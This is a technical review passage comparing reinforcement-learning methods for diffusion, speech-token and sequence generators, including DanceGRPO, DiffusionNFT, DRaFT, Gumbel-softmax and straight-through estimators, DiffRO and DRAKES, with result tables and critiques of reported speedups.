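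Unlike Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO starts all the pictures or videos in a group from the same noise, because different starting noises led to instability and reward hacking in video training. A likely reason is that training cannot change how the sampler draws its starting noise. With a shared start, every difference in reward comes from noise added during sampling, and the model can learn from those differences. DanceGRPO also differs from Flow-GRPO in training on only some of the sampling steps and leaving out the KL penalty by default.

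To train on several rewards at once, the algorithm normalises each one within the group and adds up the resulting advantages, so a reward that runs from 0 to 1 has as much influence as one that runs from 0 to 100. Xue and colleagues also replaced rewards with 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, and report that the models could learn from these too. With HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, they raised a learned score for motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85, but the same scoring model had supplied the training reward.

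Many variants have followed. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* lists applications to images, video, speech enhancement, 3D objects and robot control. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses samples from earlier versions of the model and uses importance weights to correct for the mismatch with the current version.

### DiffusionNFT

Flow-GRPO must store every latent and cannot use the fast deterministic samplers that flow models normally use. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both restrictions by using only finished images. It resembles ordinary pretraining but also learns from bad examples.

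The algorithm generates a group of pictures with any sampler and subtracts the group's mean reward. It divides by a scale $Z$, for instance the standard deviation of all the rewards, and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. Calling this clipped advantage $A$, it then sets

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}A$$

and treats $r$ as the probability that the picture is a good example. It adds noise $\epsilon$ to the finished picture $x_0$, as in pretraining, so it knows the correct velocity, $v = \epsilon - x_0$. The loss is

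$$r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2$$

with

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the velocity predicted by the model that generated the pictures, and $\beta$ sets the size of the change (it is not the weight of a KL penalty). If the trained model's velocity moves away from $v_{\text{old}}$ in some direction, $v^+$ moves the same way and $v^-$ moves the opposite way. Training therefore moves the model toward good pictures and away from bad ones.

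Expanding the squares makes this clearer. Apart from a constant, the loss equals

$$\beta^2\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}\|^2 \;-\; 2\beta A\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})\cdot(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

The first term holds the model near its old version. The second moves it towards the picture if $A$ is positive and away from it if $A$ is negative. Averaged over the pictures that could have led to a given noisy latent, the minimum is

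$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A\,(v - v_{\text{old}})\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives a larger change. If all outputs in a group have the same reward, $A$ is zero for each of them and only the first term is left, so this method also learns nothing from such a group.

Reward-weighted regression also trained on finished pictures with a denoising loss, but it performed badly in experiments by Black and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. Its weights are never negative, so they can only change how strongly the model imitates each picture. Zheng and colleagues found that training collapsed when they used only the good examples, which suggests that the bad examples account for much of the difference in results.

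The DiffusionNFT paper reports that its method was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO across four tasks. On GenEval, DiffusionNFT's score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95.

### The likelihood estimator and the loss

Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, tried to establish which part of these algorithms matters most. They varied the loss, the sampler and the way of estimating a picture's probability. One estimate adds up the log-probabilities of the sampling steps, as Flow-GRPO does. The other uses the denoising error on the finished picture:

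$$\log p_\theta(x_0) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[w(t)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t) - v\|^2\big] + \text{const}$$

With a suitable weighting $w(t)$, this is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a standard lower limit on the log-probability. The algorithm adds noise to the picture and measures how well the model predicts the velocity. If the weighted error falls from 1.00 under the old model to 0.95 under the new one, the estimated probability ratio is $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the FPO method builds its ratio from flow-matching losses in a similar way.

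The simplest loss, EPG, is close to the plain score-function gradient with the group mean as the baseline. It drops clipping and the division by the standard deviation. PEPG and PAR also limit how far each update moves the model from its previous version. The table gives results after training on GenEval, and the ImageReward score, which was not a training target. The runs used no classifier-free guidance except where noted.

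| Loss | Probability estimate | Sampler | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Sampling steps | Noisy | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| EPG | Sampling steps | Noisy, with guidance | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| EPG | Denoising error | Noisy | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| EPG | Denoising error | Deterministic | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | Denoising error | Noisy | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| PEPG | Denoising error | Deterministic | 0.96 | 1.26 |
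| PAR | Denoising error | Noisy | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| PAR | Denoising error | Deterministic | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | Denoising error | Deterministic | 0.94 | 1.03 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the estimator matters much more than the loss. The final scores only partly support this. The two estimators are compared under equal conditions only with EPG and noisy sampling without guidance, where the estimator based on sampling steps did slightly better. The loss made little difference to GenEval, but with the denoising-error estimator and noisy sampling, ImageReward ranged from 0.75 to 1.35 depending on the loss.

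The argument for using the denoising error is speed. With deterministic sampling, it reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in 90 GPU hours. According to the paper's abstract, this is 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT. With noisy sampling, it was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. Choi and colleagues used about 40 steps for a noisy sample and 10 for a deterministic one, so most of the time saved came from the faster sampler. The estimator also contributed, because the sum over sampling steps does not work with a deterministic sampler.

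A more accurate probability estimate did not improve training. For straight-line flow models, weighting the denoising error by $w(t) = (1-t)/t$ turns it into a true ELBO, but the two versions with this weighting were the only ones that did not train stably and well. This may be because the weight grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. Equal weights and weights that adapt to the size of the error both worked better, and measuring the error at one random noise level was enough. All these experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so other generators may behave differently.

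### The same model with two starting scores

Published GenEval gains for these methods are not directly comparable, even though all three groups started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Method | Guidance | Before | After | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Yes | 0.63 | 0.95 | Over 5,000 steps |
| DiffusionNFT | No | 0.24 | 0.98 | Within 1,000 steps |
| Choi and colleagues | No | 0.24 | 0.95 | 90 GPU hours |

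Choi and colleagues found that the untrained model scored 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it. For lettering, the scores were 0.12 and 0.59. A rise from 0.24 to 0.95 is more than twice as large as one from 0.63 to 0.95, but more than half of it only makes up for switching guidance off. The final scores and the time taken to reach them are therefore better comparisons than the size of the rise. Training without guidance does halve the number of network evaluations for each picture, both during training and afterwards.

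The claims about speed are also hard to reconcile. Choi and colleagues report that their method is 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT, which implies that DiffusionNFT is about 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. That is below the low end of the range that Zheng and colleagues reported. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, DiffusionNFT also finished at 0.95 rather than 0.98. Each group measured its own method as the fastest, so the order of magnitude is more trustworthy than the exact ratios.

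### What the reward has to supply

In all these methods, the reward only has to return a number for each finished picture. DDPO compares that number with the average for its prompt. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO need several scores for the same prompt, and at least two of them must differ. Adding 100 to all the scores, or multiplying them by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged. Adding a constant to every score also has no effect in DiffusionNFT, but its clipping means that a picture far above the group's average may get no more weight than one moderately above it.

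A slow reward is a bigger problem here, because each group in Flow-GRPO needs 24 reward evaluations. The algorithms still differentiate the generator's network with respect to its weights, one noise level at a time, so a developer needs access to those weights even if the reward runs behind an interface.

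## Rewards and outputs that cannot be differentiated

Reward-gradient training fails when the reward has no useful gradient, as with an object count, a file size or the output of an external simulator. It also fails when the model's output consists of discrete tokens. Developers handle both cases by replacing the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation, but the best output under the approximation may not be the best under the original.

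### Rewriting the rule

JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. It then packs the rounded numbers into a file. The rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, and the file's length is a whole number of bytes.

Black and colleagues could reward this length directly because they used sampled-reward training. Clark and colleagues needed a gradient, so they wrote a differentiable version of the compression step $c$ and the decompression step $d$, and used the reward

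$$r(x_0) = -\|x_0 - d(c(x_0))\|^2$$

with the compression ratio fixed at 4. This reward reaches its maximum of zero when a picture survives compression unchanged. File size has dropped out of it. At a ratio of exactly 4, every colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 196,608 bytes, whether it shows a forest or a blank wall, and only the damage from compression varies.

Both rewards favour pictures with little fine detail, and Clark and colleagues got plain backgrounds and smooth subjects. But once compression leaves a picture almost unchanged, their reward can barely increase, while a reward for small files still increases with every byte saved. Comparing pictures from the two experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the reward. Clark and colleagues also reversed the sign of their reward to get pictures that compress badly. With too much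 training, these pictures filled with fine texture and lost their subject, and one octopus had more than eight arms.

Object counts have to be made differentiable in another way. Clark and colleagues summed the confidence scores from OWL-ViT, a detector that takes a text query and returns a box and a score for each match. The sum is a differentiable reward because it rises slightly when a matching object becomes slightly clearer. With the prompt "a bowl of fruit" and the query "strawberry", the bowls held more strawberries as training went on. Reversing the reward for the query "person" removed the people from pictures of a farmers' market.

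This reward has no target number, so a developer who wants exactly four wolves might put the sum of the scores into the counting rule of Liu and colleagues. Four clear wolves with scores of 0.9 each would then total 3.6 and get a reward of 0.9, but eight vague shapes with scores of 0.5 each would total 4 and get the full reward of 1. The original rule counts whole detections, so it would give the four clear wolves the full reward.

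For lettering, the natural differentiable replacement for counting edits is the log-probability that a text-recognition network assigns to the requested words. This reward also depends on the network's confidence. If the network reads each letter of a ten-letter sign correctly with 90% confidence, the edit-counting rule already gives the maximum reward. The log-probability is $-1.05$ and rises to $-0.10$ at 99% confidence, so training continues to change a sign that was already correct.

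### Training a surrogate

If a simulator has no rule that can be rewritten in differentiable form, developers can run it on many examples, train a surrogate network to predict its results, and differentiate the network. Uehara and colleagues warn that this can be hard even if the simulator is accurate, because it takes data and a suitable network. In their example, simple networks predict a molecule's properties well from its molecular fingerprint, a list of the chemical fragments it contains. But the step from molecule to fingerprint has no derivative, so a differentiable surrogate cannot use these features, which are the most informative.

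The data for a surrogate can include hundreds of thousands of measurements, though few tasks have that much available. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) used surrogates for two laboratory measurements. The dataset for DNA activity had about 700,000 measured sequences. The dataset for protein stability had about half a million measured variants after filtering, down from 1.8 million.

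A surrogate with accurate values can still have a badly wrong slope. Suppose the true reward is $r(x)$ and the surrogate has learned

$$\hat r(x) = r(x) + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

Its value is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10. Ordinary regression penalises only errors in the value, while reward-gradient training uses only the slope.

The surrogate's accuracy also changes as the generator trains, because the generator starts to produce outputs unlike those in the surrogate's training data. Uehara and colleagues note that a surrogate may predict high rewards for such outputs when their real rewards are low. If new measurements are possible, they suggest repeatedly measuring the current model's outputs, refitting the surrogate, and fine-tuning the generator on it, with a bonus for exploring outputs beyond those it already makes. The generator never trains on the measurements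 directly, so each one can serve many updates, which matters when a measurement requires a laboratory experiment. If an accurate simulator is available but lacks a gradient, they recommend PPO or a form of reward-weighted regression instead, because having to train a surrogate cancels much of the speed advantage of reward-gradient training.

### A soft choice between tokens

Differentiating through discrete outputs requires a smooth version of the random draw. A language model assigns a number $\ell_i$, called a logit, to each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. One way to sample a token is to add noise to every logit and pick the token with the largest sum. If the noise is Gumbel noise, $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ with each $u_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

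Now all the randomness sits in the noise, as the pathwise gradient requires, but picking the largest sum is still a jump. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with another softmax:

$$\tilde y_i = \frac{e^{(\ell_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j+g_j)/\tau}}$$

The result is a set of weights that add up to one. Raising the temperature $\tau$ spreads them more evenly, from nearly all the weight on the winning token to about the same share for every token.

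A network can take these weights as input because its first step is to turn each token into a vector, called an embedding. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) feeds the weighted average of the embeddings into the next generation step, and gives the reward model a weighted average of the reward model's own embeddings. The reward's gradient can then flow back through the whole text.

Consider a vocabulary of three words, "awful", "fine" and "superb", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and embeddings of $-1$, 0 and 1. The reward favours even-handed reviews:

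$$R(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos \pi e\big)$$

The real reward is 1 for "fine" and 0 for the other two words, so the average reward is 0.3. The true gradient with respect to the three logits is $(-0.15,\ 0.21,\ -0.06)$, and following it makes "fine" more likely and the other two less likely. If the noise is 0.2, $-0.5$ and 1.0, the sums are $-0.49$, $-1.70$ and $-0.61$. The word "awful" has the largest sum, so it is chosen and the real reward is 0. The table shows what the reward model computes from the soft version of the same draw.

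| Temperature | "awful" | "fine" | "superb" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.136 | 0.407 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 | 0.532 | 0.047 | 0.421 | 0.970 |
| 0.1 | 0.762 | 0.000 | 0.238 | 0.463 |
| 0.02 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

At a temperature of 1, the mixture is mostly "awful" and "superb", and their average is almost exactly the embedding of "fine". The reward model therefore gives the mixture a nearly maximal reward, even though it contains little of "fine" itself. Gumbel-softmax is biased because its gradient is correct for the reward of the mixtures rather than the reward of the words.

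Lowering the temperature removes the bias but raises the variance. The derivative of the weights is

$$\frac{\partial \tilde y_i}{\partial \ell_j} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\tilde y_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \tilde y_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the weight, and the factor $1/\tau$ magnifies whatever is left. At a temperature of 0.02, the runner-up gets more than 5% of the weight in only about 4% of draws. Nearly all of the gradient comes from those few draws, multiplied by 50, much as it came from the few samples that landed on the steep ramp in the step-reward example. Nel lowers the temperature gradually during training, so that the early gradients are smooth and the later ones are closer to those for real text.

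### The straight-through estimator

Developers can also keep the real token and borrow only the gradient of the soft one. The straight-through estimator does this with one line:

$$y_{\text{ST}} = y_{\text{hard}} - \mathrm{sg}(\tilde y) + \tilde y$$

Here $y_{\text{hard}}$ has a 1 for the winning token and 0 for the rest, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operation. In the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel, so the reward model receives "awful" and returns the true reward of 0. In the backward pass, the software treats the first two terms as constants, so the gradient is that of $\tilde y$.

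The reward is now correct, but the gradient isn't. It combines the slope of the reward at "awful" with the derivative of a mixture that the reward model was never given. In effect, it estimates the reward of every other token by linear extrapolation from the chosen token. In the three-word example, the slope $R'(e) = -\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sin \pi e$ is zero at all three embeddings. The straight-through gradient is therefore zero for every draw at every temperature, although the true gradient is nonzero. This is a worst case, but a reward model that gives very confident scores to each real text comes close to it.

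Researchers have not agreed on how to avoid this choice. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) describes a trade-off between the bias of existing relaxed estimators and the variance of the score-function gradient. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), which steers a language model during generation without training it, finds that soft inputs make the reward unreliable and the straight-through estimator makes the gradient inaccurate. It mixes the soft and straight-through inputs, using a weight that it adapts at each position.

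### Speech tokens

Some text-to-speech systems also generate tokens. In Alibaba's CosyVoice 2.0, a language model reads the text and writes a sequence of speech tokens, a flow-matching model turns the tokens into acoustic features, and a vocoder turns the features into sound. In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) trained the language model with reward gradients, a method they call DiffRO.

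The obvious reward for pronunciation is the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it listens to the audio. DiffRO makes both kinds of repair. It replaces the error count with a log-probability,

$$R(Y) = \log P_{\text{ASR}}(Y \mid \tilde U)$$

where $Y$ is the text and $\tilde U$ the sequence of speech tokens, which Gumbel-softmax makes differentiable. The recogniser reads the tokens directly, so training never has to run the two later stages, which are slow. To build it, Gao and colleagues adapted an existing recogniser and trained it on more than 13,000 hours of audio. It made somewhat more errors than the original, which hears the sound itself: 11.3% against 8.67% on English, and 7.70% against 7.59% on Chinese.

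The table gives percentage word error rates for the finished audio. The models in the last three rows start from a version of CosyVoice that Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned on five Mandarin speakers.

| Model | Chinese | English | Hard cases | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2.0 | 1.56 | 2.75 | 6.91 | 9.13 | 7.43 |
| With DiffRO | 0.78 | 1.89 | 5.58 | 6.36 | 5.41 |
| Fine-tuned version | 1.50 | 4.26 | 7.90 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
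| With DPO | 1.27 | 3.28 | 6.74 | 10.4 | 9.12 |
| With DiffRO | 1.09 | 2.57 | 5.83 | 8.38 | 6.35 |

DiffRO halved the error on Chinese. Gao and colleagues measured the error with other recognisers that transcribed the audio, so the improvement is not just a better fit to the reward network. The comparison with DPO is harder to interpret because they chose the DPO pairs by speaker similarity as well as word errors, while DiffRO optimised pronunciation alone.

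A second experiment was less encouraging. Gao and colleagues also trained the reward network to rate sound quality on a five-level scale, then rewarded the language model for hitting a particular rating. They measured quality in the tokens, in the finished audio, and in tokens obtained by re-encoding that audio.

| Requested quality | Tokens | Finished audio | Re-encoded audio |
|---|---|---|---|
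| None (baseline) | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

When the target quality was 2, the tokens scored 2.20 but the audio scored 3.77, almost the same as before training. The language model had learned to produce noisy tokens, but the later stages, which had been trained only on clean audio, removed most of the noise. A different network scored the finished audio, which could explain part of the gap. However, when the original reward network scored the re-encoded audio, only about a quarter of the drop in quality remained, so the change of network is not the main explanation.

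A surrogate that reads an intermediate output can only help with properties that the intermediate output determines. DiffRO's surrogate reads speech tokens, which determine the words a listener hears, so its pronunciation reward worked. DiffRO had little control over the speaker's apparent age or gender because CosyVoice adds these mainly in the flow-matching stage. It controlled emotion better. The share of Chinese sentences that a separate classifier recognised as sad rose from 52% to 76%, and the model started to produce laughs, sobs and audible breaths.

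### Adding sampled rewards

Two months later, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS*, compared DiffRO with GRPO, which scores each output against others for the same prompt, and then combined the two. GRPO can use rules for which no differentiable model exists. One of their rules concerned length. Other researchers had found that speech models learn to talk more slowly because recognisers then make fewer mistakes. The rule therefore penalises a recording for differing from the median length $T_m$ of its group:

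$$R_i = -\frac{\big|\,|o_i| - T_m\big|}{T_m}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the recording's own length. They trained CosyVoice 2.0 with groups of eight recordings and tested it on a harder set of sentences than in the first paper. Speaker similarity, here for Chinese, measures how closely the voice matches the one requested.

| Training | Word errors, Chinese | Word errors, English | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
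| None | 4.28 | 6.07 | 77.6 |
| GRPO | 3.71 | 5.97 | 77.3 |
| DiffRO | 3.42 | 5.69 | 77.0 |
| Both | 3.78 | 6.24 | 77.0 |
| Both, filtered | 3.38 | 5.40 | 76.7 |
| Both, filtered, with length rule | 3.33 | 5.28 | 77.4 |

Simply adding the two methods together gave worse results than either one alone. Gao and colleagues traced this to the varied samples that GRPO needs. At a high sampling temperature, some recordings repeat the same token endlessly, and the reward's gradient on such a sequence is harmful. Their filter uses GRPO's group scores to select the recordings that scored above their group's average, and applies the DiffRO gradient only to those to improve them. The length rule improved the results slightly further.

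A reward for varied tokens and pitch slightly increased word errors, but the resulting speech did best in the subjective evaluation. GRPO and the combined method without the filter deteriorated quickly after about 1,500 training steps, while DiffRO remained stable. The differences between the better results are small, so the strongest evidence is for the filter, which reduced the combined method's errors by 0.4 points in Chinese and 0.8 in English.

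### DNA and protein sequences

Wang and colleagues developed DRAKES for models that generate DNA and proteins as sequences of discrete letters, with laboratory measurements as the real rewards. Neither the letters nor the measurements can be differentiated, so DRAKES uses Gumbel-softmax for the letters and learned surrogates for the measurements.

The generators are masked diffusion models, which fill in a sequence of blanks over many steps. At each step, the network gives every blank a probability of staying blank and a probability of becoming each letter. DRAKES replaces the random draw with Gumbel-softmax, so a position can be 70% blank, 20% A and 10% G. The next step averages the network's probabilities for each of these states, using the same weights. At the end, the surrogate scores the soft sequence and the gradient runs back through the steps. (The paper's printed algorithm adds the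 noise to the probabilities instead of their logarithms, which would give the wrong distribution and is presumably a misprint.) Wang and colleagues keep the temperature low, cut off the gradient after some of the steps, as DRaFT-K does, and add a KL penalty.

For DNA, Wang and colleagues aimed to increase gene activity in a line of liver cells. They trained one surrogate for fine-tuning and another, on different chromosomes, for testing. They also used an independent classifier that predicts whether a stretch of DNA is accessible in those cells, as active sequences should be. For proteins, they wanted a stable sequence that still folds into a given shape. They used another surrogate to predict stability and a structure-prediction network to check the shape.

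| Model | DNA: predicted activity | DNA: accessible | Protein: stable | Protein: right shape | Protein: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.17 | 1.5% | 36.6% | 90.9% | 34.4% |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 100% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 86.4% | 91.8% | 78.6% |

The version without a penalty scored best on the surrogates. Every protein it produced counted as stable, but about two thirds no longer folded into the right shape, so it produced proteins that were both stable and correctly folded no more often than the pretrained model did. With DNA, it scored best even on the separate test surrogate. Wang and colleagues explain that different chromosomes contain many similar sequences, so the two surrogates probably share errors. A second surrogate trained on closely related data is therefore a weak check on the first.

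On proteins, DRAKES with the penalty clearly beat the best alternative, which reached 63.6%. On DNA accessibility, a model trained to generate sequences for a requested activity level came within half a percentage point of DRAKES. The alternatives all steered or conditioned the pretrained model, and none used policy gradients, so the results don't show whether access to the reward's gradient justified replacing discrete letters with continuous approximations. The sequences had not yet been tested in the laboratory.

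### Language models

Ordinary text raises the same problem as speech tokens, yet policy-gradient methods remain the usual choice for training language models on a reward. DeepSeek, for example, used GRPO for its reasoning model R1. Nel's paper is a direct attempt to replace these methods. Nel trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier trained on 5,000 other reviews supplied the reward.

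| Method | Reward on new prompts | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.510 | Not reported |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |

The straight-through version did best by a wide margin. But the paper claims to prove that the variance of Gumbel-softmax never exceeds that of the score-function gradient, and in its own experiments the plain version's variance was more than a thousand times higher. The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that a smooth reward makes the pathwise gradient less noisy, which is not true for long chains of steps. The straight-through version's low variance is also hard to interpret, because an estimator that returns very small gradients has low variance even if they are mostly noise. Nel tested one small task, with a reward that measures only sentiment, and PPO did worse than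 the simpler REINFORCE, which may mean that PPO was poorly tuned. The result justifies trying the method on harder tasks, but it does not yet show that the method is likely to do best on them.

Several features of language models favour sampled rewards. A text's log-probability is easy to compute, unlike a picture's, and the model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel to compute the score-function gradient. By contrast, the reward's gradient has to pass back through the tokens one after another, and an answer of a thousand tokens makes a far longer chain than an image sampler with 50 steps. Memory is also a constraint, because each soft token is a list of weights over the whole vocabulary. The list has about 32,000 entries in Nel's example, and Nel kept only the largest 256.

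The reward is often the bigger obstacle. Soft tokens work only if the reward model uses the same vocabulary as the generator, or if someone builds a translation between the two vocabularies. And many rewards for language models come from a program that runs code or compares an answer with the correct one. A differentiable surrogate would have to predict whether the code works, which is much harder than running it. The variance of the score-function gradient may also matter less for language models than it does in theory. Nel cites 2024 work by Ahmadian and colleagues, who found that simple versions of REINFORCE can match PPO and argue that a pretrained model starts good enough for the variance to be manageable.

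Recent work on reasoning with soft tokens also uses sampled rewards. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) lets a language model reason in mixtures of tokens. It makes these mixtures with Gumbel-softmax, but only to add randomness for a version of GRPO. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) trains models that reason in continuous vectors. This reasoning is a differentiable function of the prompt, so the gradient could pass through every reasoning step, as it does in an earlier method called Coconut. The paper describes the computational limits of that approach as severe, and instead adds noise to the vectors and trains with reinforcement learning.

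## The two routes compared on speed, bias and cost

Developers can take either route with a learned reward and a diffusion sampler. The usual argument for using the reward's gradient is speed. Clark and colleagues reported that DRaFT raised scores from the LAION aesthetics predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO. That figure comes from a narrow test, and work from 2026 suggests the test suited DRaFT unusually well.

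### The factor of 200

Both methods trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same 45 animal names with the same predictor. The comparison counts reward queries, or pictures scored by the predictor. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries. If the factor of 200 holds at that score, DRaFT needed fewer than 250, or about 60 updates of four pictures each. Clark and colleagues got the DDPO results from Black and colleagues instead of running DDPO themselves. They got them by correspondence because the original results came from a buggy implementation.

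DRaFT needs no more compute per training picture than DDPO. DRaFT-1 runs the network for 50 steps and backpropagates through one of them. DDPO samples the same 50 steps, then runs the network forwards and backwards again at every stored step. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, DRaFT-1 uses the equivalent of about 52 forward passes per picture and DDPO about 200. Full DRaFT with checkpointing also uses about 200. DRaFT-1's advantage over DDPO is therefore probably larger in total compute than in queries.

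The comparison is narrow because its task is simple. Each prompt names one animal, and the predictor scores only the picture, so a model can score well without matching the prompt. The test doesn't require the right number of objects or a particular arrangement. The reward is a smooth neural network, so the result doesn't extend to rewards such as object counts or file sizes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model, and DDPO is one of the earliest sampled-reward methods for images. DanceGRPO later clearly outperformed DDPO with the same base model. With enough training, the methods in the 2023 test collapsed to producing very similar high-scoring pictures, so some of the measured speed reflects how quickly they approached that collapse.

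Clark and colleagues also argued that reinforcement learning had improved image models only in narrow domains, whereas they scaled DRaFT to hundreds of thousands of prompts. That contrast has weakened, since DanceGRPO used reinforcement learning to train on more than 10,000 prompts.

### One target for both routes

Lee and colleagues compare the two routes at the level of the gradient estimate. Their framework, Reward Score Matching, rests on a quantity that diffusion researchers call the score of a noisy latent:

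$$s_t(x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$$

The score is the direction in which the latent would become more plausible for its noise level. It is a derivative with respect to the latent, unlike the score-function gradient, which is taken with respect to the weights. A diffusion network already provides the score, because the predicted noise is the score multiplied by $-\sigma_t$.

Under the common objective with a KL penalty, the ideal model reweights the reference model's finished pictures by $e^{r/\beta}$. The same holds for unfinished ones:

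$$p_t^*(x_t) \propto p_t^{\text{ref}}(x_t)\,e^{V_t(x_t)/\beta}, \qquad V_t(x_t) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

$V_t$ is the value of a latent. It measures the future reward to expect from there, in an average that gives good endings extra weight. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the ideal score:

$$s_t^* = s_t^{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla_{x_t}V_t$$

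At every noise level, then, the ideal model follows the reference model plus a push towards latents with better prospects. Computing the push exactly would mean averaging over every picture a latent might become, so each method substitutes an estimate $\Psi_t$ and trains towards the result:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[C_1(t)\Big(\big\|s_\theta - (s_{\text{ref}}+\Psi_t)\big\|^2 + C_2(t)\,\big\|s_\theta - s_{\text{old}}\big\|^2\Big)\Big]$$

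$C_1$ sets how much each noise level counts. The term with $C_2$ holds the network near $s_{\text{old}}$, the score of the model that generated the current batch. For fixed $\Psi_t$, the minimum is

$$s_\theta = \frac{s_{\text{ref}}+\Psi_t + C_2\,s_{\text{old}}}{1+C_2}$$

With $C_2 = 1$, the network moves halfway from its old score to the target. With $C_2 = 0$, it goes all the way.

Lee and colleagues show that ReFL, DRaFT and Adjoint Matching all minimise versions of this loss, as do DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the push toward higher reward, and secondly in how strongly they apply it at each noise level. DiffusionNFT is closely related but does not reduce exactly to this loss, and DPO on stored comparisons does not fit this form.

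### Bias at high noise, variance at low noise

Practical reward-gradient methods often judge an unfinished picture by the network's immediate guess at the finished one. A tiny example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a picture is a single number, $-1$ or $1$ equally often, and the reward is its square. Every finished picture earns 1, so no latent has better prospects than any other and the true push is zero. The network's guess, however, is an average of the two possible endings:

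$$\hat{x}_0 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha_t x_t}{\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

For a noisy latent $x_t = 0.5$ with $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the guess is 0.32, and the slope of its square with respect to the latent is 0.38. Training on this false slope would push the latent to commit to one ending, although that would not raise the reward. More samples would not help, because each would repeat the error. At a late step with $\alpha_t = 0.95$ and $x_t = 0.95$, the guess is almost 1 and the false slope is below one millionth.

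Sampled-reward methods avoid this error by scoring finished pictures, but their estimates are noisy. The remedy is to branch, which means running several separate continuations from the same latent. Lee and colleagues derive how the variance depends on the number of branches $K$ and on the sampler's noise. For Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, their approximation makes it proportional to

$$\frac{1-t}{K\,t}$$

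A step at $t = 0.1$ is then 81 times as noisy as one at $t = 0.9$, so it would need 81 times as many branches for the same accuracy.

Existing methods partly compensate by weighting the sampling steps unequally. Many reward-gradient methods put most of their weight on low-noise steps, where the guess is good, while improved sampled-reward methods put most of theirs on high-noise steps. One such sampled-reward method is TempFlow-GRPO, a 2025 variant of Flow-GRPO that branches at chosen steps and runs the rest of the sampler without added noise.

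### The test in two dimensions

Lee and colleagues measured these errors directly on a toy problem in which the exact push has a formula. The reference distribution was a mixture of Gaussians in the plane, and the reward was simple. They compared the error of each estimate for the same amount of computation.

The one-step lookahead estimate of the reward gradient was badly biased at high noise. The estimate from complete sampled runs was unbiased but needed many more samples. Subtracting the mean reward reduced this second estimate's error without requiring more samples, as expected from theory.

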